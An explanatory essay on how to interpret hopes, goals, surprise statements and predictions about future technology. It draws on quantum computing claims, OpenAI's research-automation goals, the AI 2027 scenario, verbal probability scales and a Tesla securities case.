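Researchers would need dates or probabilities from both theorists and builders to compare them, but most people who talk about future machines give neither. They say what they hope for, what they are aiming at or what would surprise them. A listener has to know what would make such a remark false, what it implies about probability, and whether anyone could score it later before using it as evidence about timing.

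### Hope

In May 2026 Scott Aaronson, who had studied quantum computing for about 27 years, said he hoped it would turn out to be impossible. His interviewer, Boger, had asked him in *Podcast with Scott Aaronson, Professor of Computer Science, UT Austin* whether a leading sceptic might still be right. Aaronson said that anything able to stop quantum computers now would have to be a shock to physics, and that he would find such a discovery exciting. "But that's not my prediction," he added. He expects the duller outcome, in which the machines work as the theory predicts.

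People can hope for an outcome they think is unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) describes what it calls the standard account, in which people hope for an outcome if they desire it and believe it is possible. R. S. Downie wrote in 1963 that the outcome can be improbable but cannot be certain. J. P. Day, in 1969, required only "some degree of probability, however small". Almost all the philosophers in this debate agree that there is no minimum probability for hope. An optimist, by contrast, thinks the outcome is more likely than not, or at least more likely than other people think it is.

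All a listener can infer about the probability from a hope, therefore, is that the speaker thinks it is above 0% and below 100%. The engineer from the earlier example, who gives her machine a 10% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2060, could sincerely hope it arrives by either date. If it never arrived, she would be disappointed, but she would not have said anything false. Her statement would be false only if she did not want the machine, or thought its arrival by that date was impossible or certain, so nobody can score it by whether the machine arrives in time.

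Chignell (2022) reports a near-consensus among philosophers that the standard account is incomplete, because desire and a belief in possibility are not enough for hope. One objection is that a person who despairs can have both. Two physicists can want fusion power equally badly and give it the same 5% chance of arriving in their lifetimes, yet one hopes for it and the other despairs of it. Chignell answers that the hopeful physicist dwells on the fact that it is possible, while the despairing one dwells on how unlikely it is.

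Another objection is that the standard account does not explain how hope keeps people working when the odds are poor. Philip Pettit suggests that hopeful people act as if the outcome were going to happen, or had a good chance of happening. Adrienne Martin replies that they usually accept the odds as they are and consider them good enough to try.

Neither answer requires the hoped-for outcome to have a minimum probability. Chignell's two physicists agree that the probability is 5%. If Pettit is right, even a hopeful person's behaviour is poor evidence of what she expects, because the engineer might hire staff as if the machine were coming in 2029 and still put the probability at 10% when asked. A few philosophers argue that a hope is rational only if the outcome is probable enough, but people can hope irrationally. Descartes went further and thought that hope included a tendency to see the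 outcome as likely. Aaronson's remark is a good counterexample, since he hoped for one thing while predicting the opposite.

"Hopeful" is a stronger word than "hope" because it suggests that the speaker thinks the result has a fair chance, though it doesn't specify how large. In the same interview Aaronson said he was "hopeful" that within a couple of years quantum computers would calculate numbers that chemists and physicists already wanted for their own work. He would probably not have called himself hopeful that quantum computing would fail.

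He also said he would love to see quantum computers help with far more optimisation problems than theorists now expect. "I can't rule that out," he said, "but you can't bet on it either." His statement would be false only if he were in fact confident that no such advance would come, so it cannot be scored either.

### Goals

A goal sounds more like a forecast, because it comes with a date. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe separated the two by asking how the speaker would justify the statement. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) illustrates this with a student who says "I am going to fail this exam." If she is predicting, she can cite evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the class, but if she is stating an intention, she will give a reason for wanting to fail, such as annoying her parents.

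Intentions and predictions also go wrong in different ways. In Anscombe's best-known example, retold in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If his list does not match the basket, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. A forecaster is like the detective, and a company with a target date is like the shopper.

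OpenAI's dates for automating its own research are goals. In late October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "set internal goals" of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal" (post reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). But a writer at The Information called the same dates a "very specific prediction".

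Philosophers disagree about whether people who intend to do something must believe that they will. According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Paul Grice noticed that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd, which would make sense if intending to do something included believing that you will. But a forgetful man can intend to post his bills on the way to work while doubting that he will remember. Some philosophers reply that he intends only to try. Others say that forming an intention makes people more confident that they will act, but not certain. This last view fits companies best, because a target brings in money and staff and so raises the chance of success. An outsider still doesn't know how high that chance was to begin with.

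Anscombe pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that a statement like "I will finish in September" can be false because the speaker is lying about the intention or because the speaker fails to carry it out. Altman avoided the risk of being wrong in the second way by stating what OpenAI's goals were, so his statement would have been false only if OpenAI had not set them.

A goal can still be met or missed. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the goal of a research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that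 agents working alone had completed 35% of tasks of that length in October, up from 13% in March.

These figures fit the definition, since an intern works under direction and OpenAI specified no success rate. Someone who expected an intern to finish most day-long jobs alone would say the company had missed its goal. Altman's original goal also had the intern running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, the chips that power AI, but the September definition left that out. Because OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result, its success is only weak evidence that it will meet the next one.

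The next goal, an automated researcher planned for March 2028, is harder. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards it, but promised to slow down or stop if continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. That summer it had paused part of its training for two weeks after a security incident. If it stops again and has no automated researcher in March 2028, it may have had a good reason to abandon its goal, but anyone who forecast that date will still have been wrong.

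People can also report progress towards something without intending to reach it. OpenAI wrote in November that its reports "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is a process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop even better ones.

Listeners can turn a team's goal into a forecast by counting how many of its earlier dates it met. If a company has met three of its last ten deadlines and the next is about as hard, 30% is a better starting estimate of its chance of meeting that deadline than one based on its managers' determination.

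### Surprise

The economist George Shackle thought that people facing a one-off decision often have no probabilities in mind. In *Expectation in Economics* (1949), he proposed asking how surprised they would be by each outcome. His scale of "potential surprise" runs from zero, for an outcome they consider perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one they consider impossible. Unlike probabilities, these figures do not have to add up to a fixed total. Someone who has no idea whether a machine will arrive by 2036 can give zero surprise both to its arriving by then and to its not arriving. Shackle's scale would therefore answer Deutsch's complaint that the Bayesian system does not let people admit they do not know something.

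In the 1980s the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a similar scale, now called ranking theory. An outcome has rank 0 if a person does not disbelieve it, and the more firmly she disbelieves it, the higher its rank. Ranks add up along a chain of events. If doubled funding has rank 1, and a machine by 2029 has rank 2 given doubled funding, then both together have rank 3. As a rough conversion, each step up in rank is a tenfold drop in probability, so rank 1 is about one chance in ten and rank 3 about one in a thousand.

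Suppose the engineer would be surprised by any outcome she gives a 10% chance or less. She would then be surprised if the machine arrived before 2029 or had still not arrived after 2060. She would not be surprised by any date from 2029 to 2060, so all those dates are plausible.

The test has to be about arrival "this early or earlier" or "this late or later", not arrival in a single year. The engineer gives even her most likely year only about one chance in fifteen, so if the test used single years, she would be surprised whenever the machine arrived. Shackle and Spohn both treat a range of outcomes as no more surprising than its least surprising member, so if every year were surprising, arrival between 2029 and 2060 would be too, even though she thinks it 80% likely.

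A single statement of surprise sets one bound on a forecast but does not give a date. The engineer, whose median date is 2036, could say "I would be surprised if it arrived before 2029," but so could someone who expects it in 2030 or someone who thinks nobody will ever build it. If the engineer added that she would be surprised if it had not arrived by 2060, listeners would know both ends of her range, but not whether her median was 2032 or 2055.

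They would also have to guess how unlikely something must be to surprise her. The table shows how much this guess matters if her forecast follows the lognormal curve from the earlier example.

| Chance that counts as surprising | Surprised by arrival before | Surprised by absence after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | about 2028 | about 2073 |
| 10% or less | 2029 | 2060 |
| 20% or less | about 2030 | about 2048 |

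The early date hardly moves, but the late one moves by 25 years. A listener who hears "I would be surprised if we didn't have it by 2048" may think the engineer has become more optimistic, when she has only used the word "surprised" more loosely.

In 2024, Aaronson wrote that it "would be a surprise" if people could not have hundreds of error-corrected qubits, running millions of operations, within a decade, "if we really wanted that". In a talk to national security officials that September, Aaronson (2024), in *Quantum Computing*, said that if progress continued at its current rate, there would be useful fault-tolerant (error-correcting) machines in the next decade "or else something surprising happens to stop that".

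With a threshold of 10%, the September statement implies at least a 90% chance of a useful machine by September 2034, provided that progress continues at the same rate. It limits only how late the machine would arrive, so it is equally compatible with one in 2027 or 2033. The condition also makes a large difference. If Aaronson thought there was a 70% chance that progress would continue at that rate, and a 90% chance of a machine if it did, his overall probability could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on what he expected if progress slowed.

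The September statement is almost impossible to prove false. If there is no useful machine in 2034, Aaronson could say that progress slowed or that something surprising happened, and people could argue about what counts as useful. The earlier statement has a more precise milestone, but it concerns what people could build if they wanted to, so it would remain untested if governments and investors lost interest.

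A reader can score surprise statements by counting how many of the events happen. If a speaker says "I would be surprised" about a hundred unrelated events, and means that each has a chance of 10% or less, no more than about ten should happen. If thirty happen, she is overconfident. If only one does, her 10% limit held, but she could often have made a stronger claim.

In the May 2026 interview, Aaronson said that a surprise in physics could still stop quantum computers, and that he hopes for one. The surprise would be a change to the known laws of physics that has not shown up in calculations with thousands of operations but would appear in calculations with millions.

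### "It will"

Suppose the engineer says, "The machine will be working by 2040." On her curve, the chance of that is about 64%. Her statement is false if the machine is not working by the end of 2040, so it is much easier to check than a hope. But it is hard to tell how sure she claimed to be.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert something only if they know it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, he compares asserting without knowledge to giving an order without authority. By his rule, the engineer should not have said that the machine will be working by 2040. She should not say it about 2060 either, since she gives a 10% chance that it still won't be working then.

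*Iffy predictions and proper expectations* (Benton and Turri, 2013) argues that predicting is a different and weaker act than asserting. If someone asks who you predict will win a close election, you can answer "Obama will win" without claiming to know. They could reasonably ask "Why do you think that?", but "How do you know?" would be a strange reply. The paper proposes that people may predict something if their evidence makes it more likely than not. By that rule, the engineer may predict that the machine will be working by 2040, or by any date after her median of 2036.

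They place predictions on a scale of commitment, above guesses and below flat assertions and guarantees. The more speakers commit, the more credit they get if they are right and the more they lose if they are wrong.

Other philosophers think that even a flat assertion requires only belief, and that people can believe things they are far from sure of. "It will" would then mean little more than "it probably will". Ordinary speech gives each side some support. "It will be working by 2040, but I don't know that it will" sounds contradictory, as Williamson would expect, but it sounds normal if the speaker starts with "I predict that". Since the dispute is unsettled, it helps to look at what prompted the remark. An answer to "What do you predict?" probably claims less than the same words in a written plan.

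Benton and Turri also discuss a case that does not fit their rule. Before a basketball tournament with more than 64 teams, fans "predict" the winner although none of them thinks any team has a better than even chance. The fans are naming the team they think is most likely to win, and Benton and Turri are not sure whether this is a prediction or only a guess. A forecaster who has to name a single year is in the same position. If the engineer answers "2030", she is naming the year she thinks is most likely, but she gives it only a one in fifteen chance of being right.

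How listeners read "it will" also affects its score. Under the squared-error rule, in which lower is better, if the scorer reads "it will" as a 64% forecast, it scores 0.13 if the event happens and 0.41 if it does not. If the scorer reads it as a claim of certainty, it scores 0 or 1.

### "It will not"

A machine will be built if any one way of building it succeeds, so anyone who says firmly that it won't be built must rule out all of them. Suppose there are five independent ways to build it by 2040, each with a 10% chance of success. Each will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To be 99% sure that none will succeed, an expert would have to give each way a chance of only about 0.2%, and also be confident that nobody will find a sixth way.

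Sometimes a general principle rules out every route to a technology. Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine without looking at its design, because it would break the laws of thermodynamics. The mathematician Gil Kalai, the sceptic whom Boger asked about, has looked for a similar principle that would rule out large quantum computers. He thinks errors in such machines must be linked to each other in a way that defeats error correction, whatever the hardware.

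By Aaronson's account, Kalai predicted that this would become visible in machines with 50 to 100 qubits. If a calculation has a thousand operations, each 99.9% accurate, and the errors are independent, its overall accuracy should be about 37%. Kalai expected it to be much lower. Google and several other groups have since run such experiments and found that errors accumulated as if they were independent. Kalai still disputes Google's 2019 result, but Aaronson counts about a dozen others that agree with it. Kalai had the right kind of argument for a firm "never", but it led to a prediction that experimenters could test, and their results have weakened it.

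Without such a principle, a pessimist has to estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made one of the most detailed estimates in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. Their milestone was AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is deployed on a large scale. They listed ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

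Five of the ten conditions concern the technology: suitable algorithms (60%), a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and enough chips and electricity (46%). Their product is 1.1%. The other five are that the work avoids being derailed by regulation (70%), by delay caused by AI itself (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) and by economic depression (95%). Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%.

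This forecast gives a probability, but for most planning a 0.4% chance is close to "it will not". The contest's judges had put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answer the objection that they overlooked other routes by saying that they chose steps general enough to cover any kind of algorithm, and that the only specific technology they assume is electrically powered chips made in expensive factories. They also say they allowed for links between the steps, for example by assuming that a world close to transformative AI would build chip factories far faster than today's world does.

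The 0.4% estimate holds only if every step is necessary, and some may not be. For example, AI might not have to learn faster than people, because an AI that took years to learn a trade could still be useful everywhere if its owners could then copy it. Dropping that step raises the result to 1%. Someone who finds each estimate only moderately pessimistic could also reach a total 27 times higher. The ten estimates average 58% (geometric mean), and if every step had an 80% chance instead, the result would be 11%, which is within the judges' range.

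Later forecasts are much higher, though for an easier milestone. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 gave AI roughly a 40% chance of outperforming very good professionals in mainly non-physical work by 2050. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also write that it is prudent to avoid high confidence in any scenario, which is hard to reconcile with being 99.6% sure. Testing whether a forecaster's 0.4% can be trusted would take hundreds of forecasts, and hardly anyone has made that many about new technologies.

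### The statements compared

The examples in this table are all things the engineer might say about her machine.

| Statement | What would make it false | What it implies about probability | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: "I hope it arrives by 2036" | She does not want it to, or thinks it impossible or certain | More than 0%, less than 100% | No |
| Goal: "We are aiming for 2036" | She does not intend to meet the date | No figure, though having the goal probably raises the chance | As met or missed; a team's record gives a success rate |
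| Live possibility: "It might arrive by 2036" | She is confident that it will not | Too high for her to dismiss | No |
| Surprise statement: "I would be surprised if it arrived before 2029" | She would not be surprised | At most about 10%, depending on what surprises her | Only across many statements |
| Conditional forecast: "If our funding doubles, it will arrive by 2033" | The funding doubles and the machine does not arrive by then | High if the funding doubles; nothing about whether it will | Only if the funding doubles |
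| Forecast with probabilities: "There is a 50% chance by 2036" | She does not believe the figure | The stated figure | Yes, and a set of them can be tested for calibration |
| Prediction: "I predict that it will arrive by 2040" | It has not arrived by the end of 2040 | More than 50%, on Benton and Turri's account | As right or wrong |
| Categorical forecast: "It will not arrive by 2040" | It arrives by the end of 2040 | Close to 0% | As right or wrong, with the full penalty for a mistake |

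## How does a hope come to be taken for a forecast?

Near the end of a long blog post in November 2025, Aaronson wrote that quantum hardware was improving so fast that there was now "a live possibility" of a fault-tolerant (error-correcting) quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, the code-breaking method for factoring numbers, before the US presidential election in November 2028. He joked that he was saying this not only because somebody might cancel the election or runaway superintelligence might arrive first.

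The remark went viral on Twitter. One investor wrote that Aaronson, a sceptic whom "the bears" (people who expect share prices to fall) liked to quote, had made a "MAJOR capitulation". The investor added that the new date matched the plans of only one company, IonQ.

Aaronson replied in a second post that he had not surrendered. He had updated his view "mildly" after some exciting results, and he had mentioned IonQ only as the new owner of another company. He wrote that a live possibility is weaker than a probability and means roughly "I'm not confident this won't happen." He had made the remark mainly to set up the joke.

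### What the retellings lost

| | What Aaronson meant | What readers made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | He was not confident that it wouldn't happen | "A good chance" that it would |
| Milestone | A fault-tolerant machine factors 15 | A machine breaks the encryption that protects Bitcoin |
| Purpose | To set up a joke about the election | To announce a new timeline |

The investor kept the word "possibility" but treated Aaronson's remark as a surrender, which makes sense only if Aaronson had said something stronger. The quantum sceptic Gil Kalai used the phrase "a good chance" on his blog, *Combinatorics and more*, and later added Aaronson's clarification about the number 15. Investors who wanted quantum shares to rise and a sceptic who expects the machines to fail had both overstated the remark.

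Several financial websites quoted Aaronson's sentence correctly but changed its meaning by putting it in stories about a possible disaster for Bitcoin. The stories explained that a quantum computer could break the encryption behind Bitcoin, but a machine that can only factor 15 could not do this.

Aaronson was partly responsible for this confusion, because his first post did not say what the machine would have to factor. When a reader asked in the comments whether he meant broken encryption or a small demonstration, he explained that splitting 15 into 3 and 5 would count. Another reader asked how many error-corrected qubits he expected, how accurate they would be and what number they would factor. He declined to guess, except for "the safest prediction", that the numbers factored would include 15. He expects steady progress to larger numbers after that, but says he does not know how fast.

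Capitulating also means giving up an earlier position. One commenter believed that only a year before, Aaronson had been saying such machines were decades away. Aaronson asked for the quotation and said he had for several years been advising people to plan their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

Some readers had practical reasons to care about the answer. An engineer who tracks the field for a large semiconductor company wrote that he relies on Aaronson and two or three other experts when advising his employer whether to invest, and that the first post had surprised him. Other people asked Aaronson, after hearing his explanation, which quantum shares to buy. He told them that if he could time the market, he would live in a mansion with an infinity pool. A commenter thanked him for the tip and reported buying options that would pay off if IonQ's shares fell.

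The investors were right that a careful theorist had become more optimistic. But he gave no expected date, and his remark didn't support one company's schedule over another's. The warning he passed on in April 2026, that code-breaking machines might be possible by around 2029, was much stronger, but he attributed it to other people.

### Has anyone reached the milestone?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have run a fully fault-tolerant version of Shor's algorithm, even on the number 15. According to *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025), researchers first factored 15 on a quantum computer in 2001, using a machine without fault tolerance.

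The closest attempt came two months before Aaronson's remark. In *Demonstration of a Logical Architecture Uniting Motion and In-Place Entanglement*, Rines, Hall and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the algorithm to factor 15 on logical qubits. The experiment falls short of Aaronson's milestone in two ways. The code they used can detect a single error but not correct it, so they had to discard the runs in which something went wrong. They had also reduced the calculation to three qubits in advance by choosing a starting number that makes it unusually short. They stress that this shortcut depends on information equivalent to knowing the answer, so it would not work for a number nobody has factored.

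Experimenters have since come closer with other calculations. In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms*, Perlin, He and colleagues (2026) ran two algorithms, neither of them Shor's, using only fault-tolerant components. Their largest calculation used 97 physical qubits to make 12 logical ones, and its results were still better than random. However, they explain that a calculation built from fault-tolerant parts is not necessarily fault-tolerant as a whole, and that theirs was not.

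Shor's algorithm uses a lot of arithmetic. In *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition on a trapped-ion quantum computer*, Nelson, Landahl and Baczewski (2026) tested how well error-detecting codes protect addition. For one-bit numbers, the protected circuit failed about once in 17,000 runs, an estimate based on a single failure, while the unprotected one failed about once in 290. Protection also helped with two-bit and three-bit numbers, but not with four-bit numbers, such as 15, or five-bit numbers. In October 2026, Nelson and colleagues still described fault-tolerant machines as too small for interesting algorithms.

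In a press release on real-time decoding, Quantinuum (2026) announced on 2 December a fault-tolerant computation in which ordinary graphics processors worked out the corrections while the quantum computer was running. The company plans to have a fully fault-tolerant machine in 2029, after the election. Quantinuum or one of its rivals could factor 15 on a smaller machine in the roughly 23 months left before the election. If none of them does, Aaronson's remark will still have been true, because he claimed only that he could not confidently rule it out.

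### What listeners hear in "possible"

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent said he had meant a chance of about 65%. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text. They had all agreed on the wording, but their own estimates of the chance of an attack, which never came, ranged from 20% to 80%.

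Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed a fixed range for each of a few expressions. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for things they could not put a number on, and never to strengthen it with a word such as "serious". Several organisations have since adopted their own scales, which do not agree with one another.

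| Expression | Kent, 1964 | UN climate panel | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" (Kent: "probably not") | 20–40% | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| "Realistic possibility" | no number for "possible" | not used | not used | 40–50% |
| "Likely" or "probable" | 63–87% | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| "Almost certain" (climate panel: "virtually certain") | 87–99% | 99–100% | 95–99% | 95% or more |

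A British analyst who calls an event a realistic possibility means that it is nearly as likely as not, a much higher probability than Aaronson meant by a live possibility.

Members of the public disagree even more. For *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked about 1,700 people to put percentages on 23 words and phrases. Most people put a "real possibility" somewhere between about 20% and 80%. Suppose the engineer from the earlier sections, who gives her machine a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, calls that a real possibility. A listener at the bottom of the range will take her to mean about 20%, twice her figure. A listener in the middle will think she gives the machine a 50% chance by 2029, when her own median date is 2036.

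An official scale for words like "likely" does not help much if readers have to look it up. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave volunteers sentences from the climate panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. They put "very likely", which officially means more than 90%, below that figure, and "very unlikely", which officially means less than 10%, above it. Some volunteers made this mistake even with the panel's definitions in front of them. Budescu and his colleagues later found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

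Part of the shift towards the middle is unavoidable. If a phrase means 95%, a reader who misjudges it can be 40 points too low but only 5 points too high, so random mistakes lower the average estimate. Whatever the cause, if an expert calls a machine "very unlikely" by 2030 and means 3%, her audience will probably infer a higher number.

Readers interpret a probability phrase such as "likely" much more accurately when its numerical range is printed next to it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the American intelligence scale for such phrases on 924 people. Without guidance, 32% of interpretations matched the official meaning, compared with 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Letting readers click through to a table or hover over the phrase made little difference.

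### Why "possible" sounds encouraging

Some phrases that convey similar probabilities also lead people to opposite decisions. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) asked students whether a patient should try a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only about a third did when told its success was "quite uncertain", although people attach similar percentages to the two phrases. "Possible" draws attention to the chance that something will happen, and "uncertain" to the chance that it won't. If Aaronson had written that it was quite uncertain whether anyone would run Shor's algorithm by the election, he would have expressed much the same belief, and investors would probably have ignored it.

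The verb "can" causes a similar misunderstanding. In *Can > Will* (2013), Teigen and Filkuková found that people use "can" for the most extreme outcome in the range they have in mind, while listeners think the outcome is fairly probable. When an engineer says that a machine "can be ready in three years", she may mean if nothing goes wrong, but her listener may treat three years as the normal case.

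Aaronson has tried to prevent this mistake before publication. In the comments on *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, he recalled that in February 2026 some researchers sent him a draft paper about how few qubits a code-breaking machine would need. He told them to change the wording because journalists would predictably think the researchers had already broken the encryption, when they had only shown that somebody could.

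A study of health news suggests that such corrections are worth making. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. When a press release gave readers stronger advice than the paper did, 58% of the stories also exaggerated the advice, compared with 17% when the press release did not. This is a correlation, and the study did not look at dates, but it suggests that hedges often disappear before a journalist sees the claim.

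People can also drop a hedge for good reasons. The researchers who scored the military forecasters' predictions dropped the qualifiers because they needed claims that could be true or false. Anyone summarising a two-thousand-word post in one sentence must leave something out, and the qualifying clause is usually the easiest part to cut while keeping the sentence grammatical.

Listeners need different things from the remark depending on what they have to decide. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda argues that even if a code-breaking quantum computer probably won't be built in our lifetimes, that would be irrelevant to people who protect data, because their users want much better than even odds of being safe. People in his position can act on a serious possibility without treating it as a forecast, but an investor choosing between shares needs a forecast, because a fair price depends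 on how likely success is and when it will come. Investors therefore have a reason to read a probability into remarks that do not contain one, just as Rabi asked for a number when Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility".

### When speakers believe their own hopes

Speakers as well as listeners confuse hopes with forecasts. A speaker who badly wants a machine to be built may come to think it more likely. Her forecast is then sincere, but her hope has raised the probability she gives. Psychologists call this the desirability bias.

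In the classic test of whether hopes affect predictions, the experimenter tells people how many cards in a deck are marked, promises them a gain or a loss if a marked card comes up, and asks them to predict the draw. People predict a marked card more often when it would win them something. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed decades of such research in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*. They found good evidence for the effect in the card experiments, where people must answer yes or no, but much weaker evidence that wishes change the probabilities people give.

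In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions* (2010), Windschitl, Smith and colleagues proposed that people often judge the odds realistically, but when a prediction feels like a guess, they guess in the direction they would like. If the same is true of technology, a hopeful engineer's percentages may be more trustworthy than her yes-or-no answers. She thinks her machine has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, so if she has to say yes or no about that year, her wishes could easily decide her answer. They are less likely to make her say yes about 2029, which she considers improbable.

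Wishes seem to influence predictions more when people care about the outcome, as they do with a project they have worked on for ten years, than when they are predicting a draw of cards. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) asked American football fans to predict the results of games every week of the 2008 season. The fans were paid for accuracy and saw each week's results, but after four months they were still as over-optimistic about their favourite teams as they had been after four weeks. People who build new machines get much less feedback, so they may find the same bias even harder to notice in themselves.

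This evidence makes it plausible that hopes lead technologists to predict earlier dates, but none of these experiments involved a technology. Wishes are also hard to separate from knowledge in practice, because the people most involved in a technology may both want it more and know more about it.

### Just in time for the forecaster

If one popular theory is right, the influence of hope on forecasts is easy to see. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that several men who predicted that people would one day upload their minds into computers expected this to happen around the time they themselves turned seventy, just soon enough to save them. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, later proposed a general rule that the most attractive predictions about technology are set for the latest date at which the forecaster could still expect to be alive. He called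 that date the Maes–Garreau point, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

The rule is testable. If it were true, forecasters who could expect to live to 80 would predict a shorter wait as they aged. At 30 they would say the technology was almost fifty years away, and at 70 they would say almost ten.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before they die. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines, and compared those dates with the forecasters' life expectancies. The dates did not cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths. Some fell well before and others well after.

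They found instead that more than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they made the forecast, and that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. The first finding may explain why the theory about lifetimes seems convincing. If a 55-year-old says "in twenty years", she will be 75 at the predicted date, and a listener who has heard of Kelly's rule will think this confirms it. A 30-year-old who says the same thing will be only 50, but people are unlikely to remember a forecast that doesn't fit the rule.

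Armstrong and Sotala's result means that a forecaster's age is a poor reason to dismiss a predicted date, at least for AI. Hope could still affect the dates. A wish to see AI built could make everyone's forecast five years too early without making anyone predict that it would arrive near the end of their own life.

### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become better than people at programming in early 2027 and far better at everything by the end of that year. Many readers took it as a firm forecast for 2027. When the scenario was published, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both therefore thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027.

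"AI 2027" encouraged the mistake to some extent by putting the year in its title and introducing its story as a "best guess" at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. A most likely year is a best guess in one sense, but most people who hear the phrase will assume the speaker expects to be right.

The detail probably made the scenario more convincing too, although each added event makes the whole story less likely. Tversky and Kahneman showed this effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), using 115 people at a conference of professional forecasters. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. An invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than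 a suspension alone, yet the typical estimates were 0.47% for the former and 0.14% for the latter. The longer story seemed more probable because the invasion gave the forecasters a reason to imagine the suspension.

The misunderstanding made later revisions to the forecast look larger than they were. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now usually said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Kokotajlo had moved his median by two to three years, to December 2030, but a reader who believed he had firmly predicted 2027 would see a delay of almost four.

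Such a reader might also conclude that the original forecast had failed, more than a year before anyone could know whether it had. AGI did not exist at the beginning of 2026, as Kokotajlo had thought most likely all along. The authors added a note to their website explaining the difference between their most likely year and their medians, but the scenario had already been circulating for months.

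### When investors sue over a date

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a speaker stated a hope, a goal or a fact, because money depends on the answer. Elon Musk has made many statements that raise this question. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he told investors he felt very confident predicting self-driving taxis for the following year. Neither happened by the date he gave.

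American law gives companies considerable protection when they talk about the future. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, shareholders cannot win damages over a "forward-looking statement", which includes revenue forecasts and management's plans and objectives, if the company labelled it as such and added meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even without the warnings, shareholders must show that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Congress wanted companies to share their expectations without fear of a lawsuit whenever one proved wrong. This safe harbour does not cover claims about present or past facts, or statements made in connection with a company's initial public offering.

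A single sentence can state a goal and also seem to report present progress. In 2017 Tesla said that it was "on track" to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and it fell far short. Shareholders argued in *Wochos v. Tesla* that "on track" described the present state of the factory. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this argument in January 2021. The judges reasoned that anyone who announces a goal implies that it is achievable and that work is going well enough to reach it, so if such implications counted as statements of fact, the legal protection for stated goals would never apply. The shareholders needed to point to a concrete claim about past or present facts, such as a statement that Tesla had finished a particular production line.

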